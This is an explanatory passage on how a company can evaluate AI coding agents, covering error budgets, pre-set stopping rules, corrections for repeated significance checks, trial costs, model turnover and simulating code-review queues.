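An error budget sets how much failure a service may have in a given period. If the online shop aims to be available 99.9% of the time, its budget for 30 days is 43 minutes of downtime. Suppose each failed deployment blocks the checkout for four minutes. Ten failures add up to 40 minutes, which is within the budget. In the earlier example where the team doubles its deployments to 400, the 16 failures add up to 64 minutes, which exceeds the budget even though the failure rate is lower. The team would have to lower the rate to about 2.7% to stay within the budget.

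The budget therefore limits the total harm to customers, whatever the failure rate. When the team has used up its budget, it can stop releasing agents' changes, except urgent repairs, until the service recovers. A supplier's outage can also use up the budget, so the pause is a precaution and does not prove that agents were at fault.

The company should write its stopping rules before the trial begins. It might pause if the budget runs out, hold the number of agents steady if changes wait more than two days for review, and stop at once if an agent exposes customers' data, since waiting for statistical significance would then be reckless.

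A company that checks its results repeatedly needs a stricter standard for claiming success. If it checks ten times and stops as soon as a difference reaches the usual 5% significance level, its chance of a false alarm is about 19%. A simple correction is to require the 0.5% level at each check. Stopping at the first impressive result also tends to exaggerate the benefit.

Switching off the agents doesn't remove the code they wrote. The company needs a record of which changes the agents made so that it can inspect or reverse them later.

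### Is a trial worth the cost?

Most companies cannot run a trial with 406 teams, but a company that plans to introduce agents in stages can randomize the order at little extra cost, and it may already hold much of the data. The larger expense is often staff time, for example to inspect unreviewed changes. Better information can also be too expensive. In Wang's simulations of review, continual checks reduced errors in all six environments but, with invented costs, were not worth the expense in five. Zhang and Esposito show in a model that evaluation has no value if the company would do the same thing whatever the result. A company should therefore decide in advance which results would change its plans, and pay only for the evidence it needs to distinguish them.

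Trials are also slow, and AI companies may replace the model before the trial ends. Zhang and Esposito estimated that an evaluation of the interviewing agent became badly out of date after about five weeks. The estimate is imprecise because it depends on a few sudden changes, but a six-month trial of coding agents would almost certainly span several models.

The best way to keep results useful as models change is to test a rule for using agents instead of a particular model. A company might compare teams that can have any number of open agent pull requests with teams that can have at most five. The result could remain useful after the model changes because reviewers' time would still be limited, but the company would need to check it again if a new model made review much easier. In another of Wang's simulations, keeping all earlier evidence improved decisions while the best workflow stayed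 the same, but delayed the switch when a different workflow became best. Companies should date their results and give old ones less weight after a major change.

A result from one company may not apply to another, since Russo found that waits depend heavily on the repository. This is also a reason for a company to run its own trial instead of relying on someone else's. Several companies could use the same design, measure the same outcomes, and combine their results. If they published their review capacity and failure rates from before the trial, readers could judge which company most resembled their own.

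Simulation is a cheaper first step. A company can use its own records to estimate how often changes arrive, how long reviews take, how many changes reviewers send back and how many deployments fail. It should then test whether the simulation reproduces what happened in a period not used for those estimates. If it does, the company can simulate doubling the number of changes, limiting open pull requests or adding a reviewer without risking a real service.

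The simulation will be wrong if people respond in ways that are absent from the records. In the queue example, it would predict much longer waits if the number of changes grew by 20%. Reviewers might instead rush to keep the waits short, and the simulation would not show how many more faults got through. A company could measure this by adding faults to harmless test changes and comparing the share that reviewers catch in busy and quiet weeks. It could then put those detection rates into the simulation before deciding how many teams should have agents.
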